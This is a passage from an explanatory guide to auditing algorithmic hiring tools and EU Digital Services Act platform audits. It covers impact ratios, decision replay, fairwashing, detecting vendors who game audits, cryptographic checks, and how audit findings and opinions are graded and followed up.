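In both cases, the remedy is for the auditor to calculate the ratio for each employer and each type of job, and to show the pooled figure only afterwards, if at all.

An employer can also influence the result by choosing which records to hand over. DCWP's guidance allows the audit to cover only a certain period or region, though the auditor should explain why. Gerchick and colleagues cite a warning about "discrimination-hacking", in which auditors pick the data or model that gives the most favorable results. Fixing the period in the scope statement before anyone has seen a ratio removes most of the opportunity to do this.

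If there are too few historical records for a "statistically significant bias audit", the auditor may use test data, which the city defines as any data that aren't historical. The phrase is confused, because significance describes a measured difference, not an audit. If a tool is perfectly fair, a test at the usual 95% level finds a significant difference only about one time in 20, however many records there are. DCWP leaves auditors to decide what the phrase means, and its only requirement for test data is an explanation of where they came from.

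Of the 44 reports that Gerchick and colleagues analysed, 75% used historical data and 16% used test data, while for 9% the researchers could not tell. In at least one case, the auditor produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator. Random scores are unrelated to sex or race, so with enough of them every impact ratio will be close to 1, no matter how the real tool behaves. Another set of test data gave exactly the same selection rate for every group.

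The auditor could create good test data by collecting real résumés from volunteers who state their own sex and race, or by writing matched pairs of applications that differ only in details such as the name. The scores must come from the tool itself, in the version and with the settings the employer uses. Even then, the ratio describes only the test applicants. Real applicants may differ in ways the test data didn't capture, so the employer should replace the figure with one from historical data as soon as it can.

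### Guessing sex or race

Many answers are missing, but DCWP does not allow a bias audit to fill the gaps by estimating people's sex from their first names, or their race from their surnames and addresses. The reviewer in Meta's housing settlement accepted estimates of this kind.

Wrong guesses about people's sex tend to make a tool look fairer than it is. Suppose a tool advances 40% of 500 men and 20% of 500 women, a ratio of 0.50. If software guesses sex wrongly for a random 10% of each group, it counts some unsuccessful women as men and some successful men as women. The measured rates become 38% for men and 22% for women, and the ratio rises to 0.58. If 30% of the guesses are wrong, the ratio is 0.76.

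Real errors are seldom random, which makes the effect harder to predict. Software may fail to identify applicants as Black if their names are common among white people. If the hiring tool also reacts to names, these are the Black applicants it treats best, so leaving them out of the Black group would exaggerate the gap.

When most applicants have not stated their race, an official ratio calculated under the ban might miss a large disparity that a rough estimate would reveal. An auditor who thinks this has happened can report the estimate in a separate document, with the error rate of the guessing method and the results under different assumptions. It is better to get more applicants to state their race. The employer can ask them on a separate form, explain that recruiters will not see the reply, and send one reminder.

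### A checklist for the figures

An auditor can work through this list before publishing, and a reader can use it on a finished report.

- Count from the individual records. Every rate should match the counts beside it, and the totals should agree from one table to the next.
- Say which outcome counts as a success. For a tool that flags cheating, give the share of each group that it flags as well.
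- Name the comparison group for every ratio, and explain any ratio above 1.
- Put a 95% interval next to each ratio, and say how many decisions would have to change for the result to cross the threshold.
- State the threshold and when the auditor chose it. Say whether the ratio alone decides the result or the whole interval does.
- Give the number of applicants with missing data and how many of them advanced. Calculate the best and worst cases, and how lopsided the missing group would have to be to change the result.
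- Use the employer's real cut-off. For a score, add several other cut-offs, including any the employer is considering.
- Show the employer's own applicants separately from anyone else's, and separate different kinds of job.
- Give the dates, the regions and the version of the tool, with a reason for each set of records left out.
- If the audit uses test data, confirm that the tool itself scored them, and describe how the auditor obtained them.
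- Publish the counts for small groups even when they are too small for a ratio.
- Keep guesses about sex or race out of the main calculation.

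## Showing the auditor how decisions are made

A bias audit of historical data depends on the tool's log. If the log contains the wrong score for some applicants, the auditor can count every entry correctly and still get the wrong ratio. Many vendors and employers describe their decisions as transparent or traceable. An auditor can test that claim by trying to reproduce past decisions.

Verma and colleagues distinguish transparency, the availability of information about a system, from explainability, which means making its decisions understandable to people. A vendor could publish its whole design and still be unable to say why the tool rejected a particular applicant. The auditor therefore needs a narrower criterion than "transparent", for example:

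> For at least 95% of applications, the employer can produce a record from which the auditor can reproduce the score and the decision.

### Replaying past decisions

For the invented employer, the test has five steps.

1. The employer provides a numbered list of every application in the period. The auditor compares the total with a count from outside the tool, such as the number of confirmation emails that applicants received.
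2. Once the list is final, the auditor draws applications from it at random.
3. The employer hands over the decision record for each one.
4. The auditor runs the stored inputs through the model version named in the record.
5. The auditor compares the new result with the old one and checks the rest of the record.

| Part of the record | Example | What the auditor checks |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The résumé and form from 11 March 2026 | These are the original files, not a profile that the applicant has since updated |
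| Model version | 4.2 | The vendor can still run this version |
| Output | A score of 37 | A new run also gives 37 |
| Threshold | 40 | The history of the employer's settings shows a cut-off of 40 on that date |
| Human action | A recruiter confirmed the rejection the next morning | The recruiter opened the application first |
| Reason given | Less than two years of customer-service experience | The résumé supports this, and it affected the score |

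Suppose the new run gives a score of 41 instead of 37.0. The model may be unchanged, but the vendor may have updated the program that extracts text from résumés. In that case, the version number does not cover the whole system. This mismatch is serious because the applicant would now advance, whereas a change from 37.0 to 37.1 would not matter. The auditor should decide what counts as a mismatch before starting, and should treat every missing record as a mismatch.

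The auditor should also run the model personally, in a secure room if necessary, or at least watch the vendor run it. An unobserved vendor could copy the scores from the log instead of running the model.

A replay tests the software well but the recruiters poorly. If the log shows that a recruiter confirmed 60 rejections in two minutes, nobody was really reviewing them. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* recommends reviewing the organisation's processes, which helps here. An auditor who spends a morning beside a recruiter can learn whether "confirmed" in the log means that the recruiter considered the application or only clicked the button.

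### How much 60 decisions can show

Suppose the auditor replays 60 decisions and finds no mismatch. If a share *p* of all the records were wrong, the chance of drawing 60 good ones would be (1 − *p*)<sup>60</sup>. That chance falls to 5% when

*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/60</sup> ≈ 4.9%

so the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the true mismatch rate is no higher than about 4.9%. If there were 10,000 applications, up to 490 of them could still have a faulty record.

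| Decisions replayed | Upper limit if none mismatch | Upper limit if one mismatches |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | 7.7% |
| 150 | 2.0% | 3.1% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |

With a criterion of 5%, the auditor could replay 60 decisions and allow no mismatches, or replay 93 and allow one. The auditor has to choose the plan beforehand. If the auditor kept adding decisions after a failure until the figures looked acceptable, the 95% confidence level would no longer hold.

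A random sample can miss rare events. If recruiters overrule the score in 2% of cases, a sample of 60 has a 30% chance of including none of them. The auditor should therefore draw a separate sample of overrides, and another of applications close to the cut-off, where a small error changes the decision. The report should present these results separately from those of the main sample, because the two extra samples do not represent all applicants.

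### The documents behind the record

A replay can confirm that the tool gave someone a 37 but not that the score was a sensible thing to calculate. For that the auditor needs documents:

- a statement of the tool's purpose, including what the model predicts;
- a description of the training data, with its source and how people labelled it;
- a dated history of model versions;
- a log of changes to the settings, with who approved each new cut-off and why;
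- a log of overrides, with the recruiters' reasons.

EU law will require most of the first three. The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists the technical documentation that the AI Act requires from providers of high-risk systems, which include hiring tools. The documentation covers the system's intended purpose, what it is designed to optimise, the origin and labelling of its data, how each version relates to earlier ones, and relevant changes over its lifetime. The people responsible must date and sign the test reports. Under the European Commission's *Article 11*, small firms may supply the information in simplified form. But the annex applies to providers, so it does not require a record of each employer's cut-offs or overrides.

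The Act's rule on logs is less specific. Under *Article 12*, as published by the Future of Life Institute, a high-risk system must be able to automatically record events throughout its lifetime that are relevant to spotting risks and substantial modifications, and to monitoring the system in use. Remote biometric identification is the only use for which the article lists particular fields, such as the start and end of each use and the people who verified a match. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on what data to record. A hiring vendor could therefore argue that a log without the cut-off complies.

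Technical standards should eventually supply some of the detail. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025) describes a draft international standard that would have systems log routine operation, automated checks and human interventions, along with the time and the component involved. The draft prescribes no fixed format. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that this standard had reached its final draft and that its European counterpart was still at the enquiry stage.

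According to the National Law Review, these duties start on 2 December 2027 for hiring tools, under an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026. Until then, an auditor in the EU usually has to rely on the contract to get such records.

Even after 2027, the minimum retention period may be too short for an annual audit. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, employers must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* gives the same minimum for vendors. An auditor who arrives in January to review the previous year might find nothing from before July. The contract between the employer and the vendor should require both to keep their records until the audit is over. Data protection law may limit how long they can hold rejected applicants' résumés, so the employer could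 instead keep a random sample from each month. The vendor's log usually contains the score and the employer's contains the decision, so each application needs the same number in both logs.

A log retention policy is weak evidence on its own. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that many mid-sized companies have one but cannot show that it covers a particular AI system or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs. The auditor can test this by picking an application and watching staff find its log. IAPP also considers organisation charts weak proof of human oversight. Better evidence includes a named reviewer with the authority to intervene, a stated trigger for doing so, and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

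### Testing the reason given

The record in the example lists too little experience as the reason for the rejection. To test this, the auditor changes the applicant's experience from one year to three, keeps everything else the same and runs the tool again. If the score rises from 37 to 44, experience made the difference. If it rises only to 38, the stated reason was wrong or incomplete.

The auditor needs a comparison to interpret the results for a whole sample. Suppose that changing the factor named in the reason reverses 45 of 60 rejections, while changing another factor by a similar amount reverses 12. The reasons then contain information about the decisions. If each change reversed about 12, the employer could have picked its reasons at random.

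This test can miss a factor that matters when an applicant has two weaknesses, each enough to keep the score below 40, because correcting one leaves the decision unchanged. The auditor should therefore look at the score as well as the decision, and try changing both factors together. The altered application must also be plausible. If a résumé claims three years of experience but lists one year of jobs, the contradiction itself may affect the score.

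A reason can pass this test and still mislead. Suppose the tool requires two years of experience from women but only one from men. If it rejects a woman with 18 months for lack of experience, the reason is true, because she would have advanced with more, but it conceals the discrimination. The auditor can detect the discrimination only by changing details that the reason does not mention, such as the applicant's name, and running the tool again.

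### Fairwashing

Researchers call it "fairwashing" when a company gives a fair-looking explanation for unfair decisions. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites studies from 2019 onwards showing that such explanations can conceal discrimination.

A company can explain a complicated model to the auditor by giving a simple rule that reaches nearly the same decisions. For example, a vendor might say that its tool in effect advances anyone with two years of experience and a relevant qualification. However, several rules may fit the model about equally well, and the company can present the one that looks fairest.

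| | Men advanced | Women advanced | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the tool did | 200 of 500 | 130 of 500 | 0.65 |
| What the simple rule would do | 200 of 500 | 200 of 500 | 1.00 |

The rule agrees with the tool on 920 of the 1,000 applicants, but 70 of the other 80 are women whom the tool rejected and the rule would advance. The high overall agreement therefore makes the rule seem a more faithful explanation than it is. An auditor should check which applicants the two disagree on and calculate the impact ratio from the tool's own decisions, never from those of a simplified version.

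A vendor could also do this by accident if its engineers chose the rule because it was easy to understand. The studies concern what a company could do, so they don't help an auditor estimate how often companies do it.

### When the output varies

If the tool uses a language model to score résumés, the same résumé may get 37 on one run and 42 on the next, because such models usually generate text partly at random. The decision record then also needs the full prompt, the settings that control the randomness, and any documents supplied to the model. Even then, the output can vary slightly with how the supplier's computers process requests, and the supplier may have withdrawn the model before the audit.

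The auditor can deal with the variation by running each application 20 times. If the logged decision never appears in those runs, the auditor should count it as a mismatch, because any decision with a probability of 14% or more would probably have appeared at least once.

Suppose 50 of the 60 applications get the logged decision every time, and the other ten get one decision in 70% of runs and the opposite in 30%. If the employer ran each application only once for the log, it should contain the less common decision for about three of the ten. If it contained none, which would happen by chance less than 3% of the time, the auditor should ask whether someone ran those applications more than once and kept the preferred result. The variation is also a finding, since chance helped decide the outcome for one applicant in six. The employer could reduce the variation by averaging several runs.

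A language model can also write out its reasoning. This text is more output and may not describe what caused the score, but it can suggest what to test.

The auditor tests the model's stated reasoning like any other reason, with repeated runs. If an applicant advances in 6 of 20 runs, and in 14 of 20 after the auditor adds the experience that the model said was missing, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The auditor can then add another detail to the application, such as membership of a women's football club. If the applicant now advances less often and the model still cites only experience, its stated reasoning leaves out a factor that affected the decision.

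### Is this the system that people face?

The tool that passes all of these tests could differ from the one used on applicants. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) lists three ways a dishonest platform can game an audit: giving fair-looking explanations, supplying a biased sample of data, and answering the auditor differently from ordinary users.

A platform can alter the evidence that outsiders use to check it. Meta runs a public library of the advertisements on its platforms. According to a 2025 Reuters report that Godinot and colleagues cite, Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements. It then ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted what it found. The regulators saw a cleaner library, but Meta had avoided the cost of checking advertisers systematically. Evidence can also change without any intent to deceive.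 Godinot and colleagues mention a 2020 study of polarisation on Facebook during which the algorithm changed without notice.

The easiest check is to submit test applications without telling the vendor and compare them with the log. With the employer's consent, the auditor submits them through the ordinary form over several weeks, then requests the log for the whole period. If any are missing, the log is incomplete. If they are all there, the auditor runs them through the copy of the model provided for the audit. If the scores differ from those in the log, the copy is not the tool that applicants faced. Sixty matching scores would again give a limit of 4.9%, but only for applications like those the auditor wrote. A vendor that recognises test applications could also handle them differently.

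Unannounced queries also help reveal when an employer has handed over only selected records, because an employer that submits only its better months will probably leave out some of the test applications. A record can mislead even if nobody has tampered with it. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a monitoring service that observed 3,413 public web addresses. It had to exclude 82 because it might have read only part of the page, and it had stopped reading 74 of these exactly at its size limit.

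Ghanem and Al-Bander recommend noting on every important record whether the collection finished, what population it came from, and what was left out and why. For the hiring log, the auditor might write: "All applications from 1 January to 30 June; export complete; 212 withdrawn applications left out."

### Hiding which answers count

A provider that knows which queries belong to the audit needs to falsify very few answers. Godinot and colleagues calculate the minimum for an audit that compares two groups' selection rates:

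answers to change ≥ (true gap − permitted gap) × size of the smaller group

Suppose the auditor sends 200 applications from men and 200 from women, the true gap between the two groups is 0.10, and the criterion permits a gap of up to 0.05. The vendor can pass by changing ten of its 400 answers.

The auditor can catch this with check queries, for which it already knows the tool's real answer, perhaps from unannounced applications. If the vendor changes *m* of *n* answers, and the audit includes *k* check queries that each have a probability *q* of looking like all the others, then

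probability of catching the vendor = 1 − (1 − *qm*/*n*)<sup>*k*</sup>

With *q* at 0.8, five check queries would catch this vendor about 10% of the time and 50 would catch it 64% of the time.

Godinot and colleagues propose making the vendor's task harder by hiding the audit in a larger set.

1. The auditor and the vendor agree on, say, 2,000 applications that represent real applicants.
2. The vendor scores all 2,000 and commits to the answers, so that it cannot change them later.
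3. The auditor retrieves 400 of the answers through "private information retrieval", a cryptographic method for fetching items from a database without revealing which ones.

The vendor now has to make all 2,000 answers look fair. To be safe, it might remove the whole gap, which means changing 100 answers, or 5% instead of 2.5%. Five check queries would then detect the changes 18% of the time, and 50 would detect them 87% of the time.

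The researchers applied their formulas to data on credit defaults, reoffending and hate speech, assuming a provider that wanted to hide half of its gap. With 50 check queries, the probability of detection rose from 68% to 90% for the comparison by race in the reoffending data. In the hate-speech data, where the smaller group made up 8% of the set, it rose from 1.5% to 2.8%, so the method helps little with small groups. Retrieving each answer from a one-gigabyte database takes only about a tenth of a second.

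These figures make the improvement look more certain than it is. Detection roughly doubled in most comparisons because the researchers assumed that a provider facing a hidden audit would remove its whole gap instead of half. A provider willing to risk failing could change fewer answers and would be harder to catch. The protocol also doesn't stop a provider from falsifying answers throughout the larger set, though it makes doing so riskier.

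### Fingerprints and zero-knowledge proofs

A cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. Any change to the file produces a different string, and nobody can feasibly construct another file with the same one. If the vendor gives the auditor the fingerprint of version 4.2 in January, the auditor can check in June that the file is the same. Calculating the fingerprint takes very little computing power. However, a match doesn't show that the vendor is actually running that file. Even if the vendor's software writes the fingerprint into each decision record, the auditor still has to trust that software to record the right one.

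A zero-knowledge proof lets a company prove that it carried out a calculation correctly on secret data, without revealing the data. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) presents a system that uses these proofs to audit models, so the auditor does not have to trust the company or a third party. The company publishes fingerprints of its training data and model, with a proof that training on those data produced that model. The auditor then sends a calculation, such as the selection rate for each group. The company runs it on the secret model and returns the result with another proof, which anyone can check.

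Checking a proof took about 10 milliseconds, but producing one was far slower. A single training step on one image took between 48 and 328 seconds, depending on the precision. The researchers estimated these costs:

| Audit | Cost |
|---|---|
| Whether a film recommender ranks an item lower than it should, to within 5 percentage points | $0.42 |
| The same, to within 1 percentage point | $10.59 |
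| Demographic make-up of about 1,000 training images, or a copyright check on them | $108 |
| Effect of a change to the recommender, which means training it twice | $8,456 |

These are modest sums, and the researchers compare the largest with the $13 million average cost of auditing the accounts of an S&P 500 company. The comparison is flattering because their models were small image classifiers and a recommender for about 3,700 films. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey published in June, still describes researchers as beginning "to formalize and prototype" proofs of training. Training is easier to prove for simple models, and the survey mentions a method for proving that a company trained a decision tree under fairness constraints, without revealing the tree or its data.

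Waiwitlikhit and colleagues acknowledge that their system reveals the model's architecture and does not protect against manipulated data. A vendor could also prove that one model is fair and use another for real applicants, unless it attached a proof to every decision. Audits in which several auditors pool their results have the same weakness. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* warns that a platform might collude with an auditor, and that a proof that an auditor calculated correctly does not show that its inputs were the model's real answers.

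| Check | What it proves | Cost | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unannounced queries | The log and the audit copy match the tool's real behaviour on those queries | Staff time and the employer's consent | The vendor may recognise them |
| Hidden audit set | Nothing for certain, but the vendor has to falsify more answers to pass | More applications to score, and some cryptographic software | Weak for small groups or few check queries |
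| Fingerprint | Two files are identical | Almost none | The vendor may be running a different file |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The company ran the agreed calculation on the model it had committed to | From under a dollar to thousands for small models | Real applicants may face a different model |

For most hiring tools, fingerprints and unannounced queries are enough at first, because each covers much of what the other misses. Zero-knowledge proofs make the most sense when a vendor with a small model refuses to let anyone see it.

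Despite these checks, the vendor could release version 4.3 the day after the audit. A model fingerprint in every decision record would at least show which decisions came from the audited version. The employer could also run the 60 sampled applications through the new version and count how many decisions change. The settings file needs a fingerprint too, because raising the employer's cut-off from 40 to 50 may sharply lower the impact ratio without changing the model's fingerprint.

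## Reaching an opinion and following it up

The auditor of the hypothetical hiring tool has now counted the applications, replayed a sample of decisions and tested the vendor's reasons. The auditor still has to write down what is wrong, how certain that is, and who should fix it and by when.

### Writing one finding

In the earlier example, the tool advanced 200 of 500 men and 120 of 400 women. As a finding, this has six parts.

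| Part | In the hiring audit |
|---|---|
| Criterion | At the employer's cut-off of 40, the impact ratio must be at least 0.8; the auditor set this limit before seeing any data |
| What the auditor found | The tool advanced 40% of men and 30% of women, a ratio of 0.75, so it fails |
| Evidence | The auditor counted all 900 records from January to June 2026; the 95% interval is 0.62 to 0.90 |
| Cause | The tool deducts points for gaps in employment; rescored without the deduction, 206 men and 142 women would have advanced, a ratio of 0.86 |
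| Effect | At the men's rate 160 women would have advanced, 40 more than did |
| Recommendation | The vendor removes the deduction by 30 September, and the auditor then tests the tool again |

Separating the parts of a finding lets the vendor accept the count and still dispute the cause. The cause is the easiest part to get wrong. Here the auditor tested it by rescoring every application without the deduction. An auditor who had only noticed that more women have gaps in employment should write "cause unknown". The effect also needs care, because the figure of 40 does not show which women lost out.

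A recommendation should name a change that somebody can later check. Many recommendations in the first audits under the EU's Digital Services Act did not. According to Albert, the auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search all recommended clearer internal policies on when a new feature needs its own risk assessment, which a platform can write without changing anything else. The auditors did not say whether any feature launched that year should have had an assessment.

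### How much evidence is enough

An opinion with reasonable assurance takes the form "the tool met the criterion". *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) explains that the European Commission's rules for platform audits require this level of assurance, which they define as "high but not absolute" and based on sufficient, appropriate evidence. For the hiring tool, the auditor would need to count the records and replay decisions.

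With limited assurance, the auditor does less work, perhaps reading the employer's spreadsheet and questioning the staff who made it. The opinion is usually worded negatively, such as "nothing came to our attention to suggest that the tool failed the criterion". An auditor who had barely checked could truthfully write the same thing, so readers need a list of what the auditor did.

The auditor also has to decide which errors are material, meaning large enough to change what a sensible reader would conclude. Suppose a platform reports that it removed 1,000,000 posts and the auditor counts 990,000. The 1% error hardly matters for the total, but if the platform listed all 10,000 missing posts as Maltese, its Maltese figure may be useless. The auditor should therefore set an error limit for each group or language that readers will look up, as well as for the total.

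Zornetta notes that auditors must check that a platform's transparency reports are free from "material error or omission", but that the Commission's rules never define a material error. This leaves the judgement to the auditor, so two auditors could find the same mistake and reach different conclusions.

### When to give no conclusion

Sometimes an auditor cannot reach a conclusion, for example because an employer refused to hand over its records or only 30 women applied. The auditor should then say what was missing, what else it tried and what would settle the question. In the second round of platform audits, the shopping site Zalando had one of the highest shares of duties without a conclusion, because its auditor lacked evidence.

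Missing evidence can itself also be a failure. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to keep the documents behind their risk assessments. X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, could not verify that X had kept these documents, or that they had existed, and gave no conclusion on that duty. A stricter auditor could have called this non-compliance, since a company that must keep a document ought to be able to produce it. If auditors give no conclusion in such cases, a company with poor records gets a milder result than one whose records show a bad decision.

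### How the Digital Services Act grades platforms

The Act's yearly audit of the largest platforms and search engines covers dozens of separate duties, along with any voluntary codes of conduct the company has signed under the Act. For each duty, the auditor chooses among three grades:

- "Positive" means that the platform complied.
- "Positive with comments" means that it complied, but the auditor has remarks about its benchmarks or suggests improvements that are not substantive.
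- "Negative" means that it did not comply.

One negative grade makes the overall opinion negative. If no grade is negative, one "positive with comments" makes the overall opinion "positive with comments".

This rule makes the overall opinion almost useless for comparing platforms. Suppose a platform has 50 duties and an independent 6% chance of failing each one. The chance of at least one failure is

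1 − 0.94<sup>50</sup> ≈ 95%

With an 11% chance of failing each duty, it is 99.7%. A platform could fix nearly half its failures and still get the same overall opinion.

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the first round of reports, published in 2024, with the second, published in 2025. Auditors gave a negative overall opinion to 84% of services in the first round and 83% (19 of 23) in the second. The grades for individual duties changed more than the overall opinions did.

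| Grade for a single duty | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

KPMG sells these audits. Its first-round clients included TikTok and AliExpress, and its report ends with a list of experts whom platforms can contact. KPMG therefore has an interest in showing that audits work, although anyone can check its count against the public reports.

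The count also has weaknesses unrelated to KPMG's motives. The grades add up to 100%, so they seem to leave out duties on which an auditor gave no conclusion. Four services were new in the second round. Auditors also grade at different levels of detail. In the second round, Wikipedia's auditor graded whole articles of the Act, and KPMG applied each grade to every duty in the article, so one negative grade counted several times. This may partly explain why Wikipedia went from no negative grades to the highest share of them.

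### Better platforms or easier audits?

Platforms may have complied better in the second round, but the auditors may also have applied easier criteria or judged more leniently.

Better compliance is believable where the duty is concrete, because a company can fix a notice or a button in a year and an auditor can see whether it has. Platforms must give users reasons when they remove a post, and negative grades on one part of this duty fell from 26% to 5%. Negative grades on the ban on manipulative design also fell, from roughly 26% to 5%.

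Some grades got much worse, which counts against the idea that auditors became more lenient on every duty. Platforms must tell people who report illegal content what they decided and how to challenge the decision. The share of negative grades rose from 15% to 43% on this duty, and from zero to 23% on the duty to give priority to trusted flaggers.

Easier criteria could explain why grades for recommender systems improved. Platforms must disclose the main factors that determine what users see. Between 13% and 25% of grades on parts of this duty were negative in the first round, and none were in the second. Yet KPMG writes that many platforms still do not explain well enough how they weight those factors. An auditor who once failed a platform for this may now pass it with a comment. Platforms also still supply the benchmarks for many duties.

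A change of auditor can have the same effect. FTI failed X on at least two of its risk duties, but its replacement, BDO, gave X no negative grades.

The improvement is least convincing for the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks. The European Partnership for Democracy (EPD) and the Civil Liberties Union for Europe compared two years of the platforms' own risk reports and found "no meaningful evolution" in how platforms described and handled threats to elections and public debate. ECNL's *Five lessons from three years of risk assessments under the Digital Services Act* (2026) concludes that these assessments are unlikely to provide meaningful accountability in their present form. All three groups campaign for stricter rules, and they reviewed the risk reports rather than the audits. But their findings are compatible with the auditors' grades, because most auditors checked whether a platform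 had a documented process, not whether it had identified the right risks.

The three explanations are hard to separate because the auditors published so little about their tests. Holznagel quotes Ernst & Young's account of checking whether Facebook confirms reports of illegal content. The auditor inspected "a submission" and saw that a receipt went out. If that was one submission, the upper limit on the failure rate is 95% by the formula from the replay test. One test of an automatic system is more informative than that limit suggests, because the system treats similar submissions alike, but it is weak evidence of what happens when people report from another device or without an account. To find out whether auditors had become more lenient, the Commission could give a second firm the same evidence for a few duties and compare the grades.

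### The gaps left by open investigations

Because of the Commission's investigations, Ernst & Young gave no conclusion on 14 of Facebook's duties in the first round, and KPMG left out six of TikTok's.

Holznagel considers this illegitimate. The Act allows a company to redact sensitive passages from the published report, but nothing in it allows an auditor to skip a duty. Nor had Facebook withheld anything, since Ernst & Young wrote that it "cooperated fully". An auditor could give a conclusion and state its limits:

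> On the evidence we examined up to 31 August, the platform did not comply with this duty. The Commission is investigating the same matter and may have evidence that we have not seen.

In the second round, auditors reached no conclusion on whether 18% of services had met the main duty to assess risks, and concluded that 5% had not. If every service without a conclusion had failed, the failure rate would have been 23%. The overall opinions were also inconsistent. Because of the number of open investigations, X's auditor gave a negative overall opinion, while the auditor of Facebook and Instagram gave none.

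These gaps can hide what a reader most needs to know. In July 2026 the Commission fined AliExpress €550 million for breaching the risk duties on which its first auditor had given no conclusion. This was the largest penalty under the Act so far, according to Corder (2026), in *EU hits AliExpress with a record 550 million-euro fine*. AliExpress called the fine disproportionate. Ernicke (2026), in *EU verhängt Millionenstrafe gegen AliExpress*, reports that one of the company's faults was judging the scale of illegal listings by a single metric that covered only part of its moderation. An auditor could have noticed that by reading the risk assessment, without the Commission's evidence.

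### The third round

Platforms were publishing the third round of reports in late 2026, but some were still missing on 1 December, so it is too early for a full comparison. Scott and Jahangir report that most companies now measure their protection of children against guidelines the Commission issued in July 2025. Pornhub again refused to verify ages across its site, arguing that this would push people towards less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy. FTI rejected that argument and failed it again.

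The new totals will be hard to compare with the old ones. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* explains that the third round adds a code of conduct on disinformation and new rules on researchers' access to data. More negative grades could therefore mean that auditors tested more, not that platforms got worse.

### Audit-washing

Audit-washing is the use of a narrow audit to support a broad claim, which can happen without anyone lying. In the first-round report on YouTube, Ernst & Young stated that it gave no "form of assurance" on the design, operation and monitoring of the platform's algorithms. KPMG and Deloitte included similar statements in their reports on TikTok and LinkedIn. Each platform can truthfully say that an independent firm audited its compliance with the Digital Services Act, and most people would assume the audit covered the algorithm that picks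 the next video.

New York's hiring audits can be misread in the same way. The law sets no pass mark, so a tool that has "passed", as Eightfold's did despite its missing data, has met a standard that somebody else chose. A dashboard can mislead more than the word "passed". Suppose a vendor shows 23 impact ratios as 23 green lights, one for each ratio above 0.8. A ratio of 0.81 based on 30 people would look the same as one of 0.99 based on 10,000, and no light would turn red if the tool rejected every applicant over 50, because the ratios don't cover age.

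| What the auditor did | A claim it supports | A claim that goes too far |
|---|---|---|
| Compared selection rates by sex and race | "From January to June 2026, every impact ratio was above 0.8" | "Our tool is free of bias" |
| Checked that a platform had documented its risk assessment | "The platform has a documented process" | "The platform's risks are under control" |
| Tested one version for one employer | "Version 4.2 met the criterion at this employer" | "Our AI is independently audited" |

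The auditor can help prevent misleading claims about the opinion with a contract that lets the client quote it only alongside a sentence on its scope. The auditor should also be free to correct a misleading claim in public, because otherwise only the client can speak about the result.

### The response and the re-test

An auditee should answer each recommendation in writing, saying whether it accepts the recommendation, who will carry it out and by what date. Under the Digital Services Act, a platform that receives an audit opinion that is not positive has one month to produce an "audit implementation report". If it rejects a recommendation, it has to give reasons and describe any other measures it will take to comply.

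An audited company's response remains unproven until someone tests the change. BDO wrote in the 2025 audit report published by X that it had not examined the information in X's implementation report. The next auditor may do so a year later. KPMG found that platforms had quickly corrected how they handle reports of illegal content, but it found little evidence that the corrections would last.

Re-testing the hiring tool takes two steps. First, the auditor runs the 900 old applications through the corrected tool. Because the applicants are the same, any change in the ratio comes from the tool. The vendor may have adjusted the tool to suit those 900 people, so the auditor then checks the ratio among new applicants too.

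Suppose over the next three months the tool advances 100 of 250 men and 70 of 200 women. The ratio is 0.88, up from 0.75, but its 95% interval runs from 0.69 to 1.11, so the data on new applicants alone aren't enough to conclude that the correction worked. The auditor should record the finding as "corrected, awaiting more data" and close it only after counting more applicants.

The deadline for fixing a problem should depend on the harm it causes. An employer can take a month to supply a missing document, but one whose tool is rejecting qualified people every day should have recruiters read the rejected applications until the re-test.

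### When an opinion lapses

An opinion describes a past period. BDO's audit of X covered 24 August 2024 to 30 June 2025, and X published it in late November, when that period had been over for almost five months. Readers will still treat it as current unless the auditor states when it expires:

> This opinion covers version 4.2 of the tool at a cut-off of 40, for customer-service jobs in New York. It lapses on 30 June 2027, or earlier if the vendor changes the model or the employer changes the cut-off or the kind of job. The employer will tell the auditor about any such change within five working days.

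A lapsed opinion doesn't always mean a new audit. A short check often shows whether the old result still holds.

| Change | Short check | Reason for a full audit |
|---|---|---|
| New version | Score a sample of old applications with both versions | Many decisions change, or the changes fall mostly on one group |
| New cut-off | Recalculate the impact ratio from the stored scores | The ratio is now below 0.8 |
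| New population, such as applicants for warehouse jobs | Count the first few hundred new applicants | The selection rates differ clearly from the old ones, or the score was never meant for that job |

A new population is the easiest of these to miss because the software itself has not changed. An employer that starts advertising on a different website may get very different applicants within a week.

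### Do audits change anything?

The best evidence that a published audit can change a product comes from software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru named three companies, Microsoft, IBM and Face++, whose software made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. When Raji and Buolamwini retested the products for *Actionable Auditing* (2019), error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named, had error rates of 31% and 22.5% for the same group.

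That comparison suggests that being named made a difference but does not prove it. Nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in the first round, so they may have improved too. The second test also reused the photographs from the first, so the named companies could have prepared for them.

There is less evidence that audits lead to change under the Digital Services Act. Scott (2025), in *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks*, describes how the Commission and national regulators reviewed the first risk assessments and audits to list the most common risks. But the Commission seems to rely mainly on other evidence when it builds a case.

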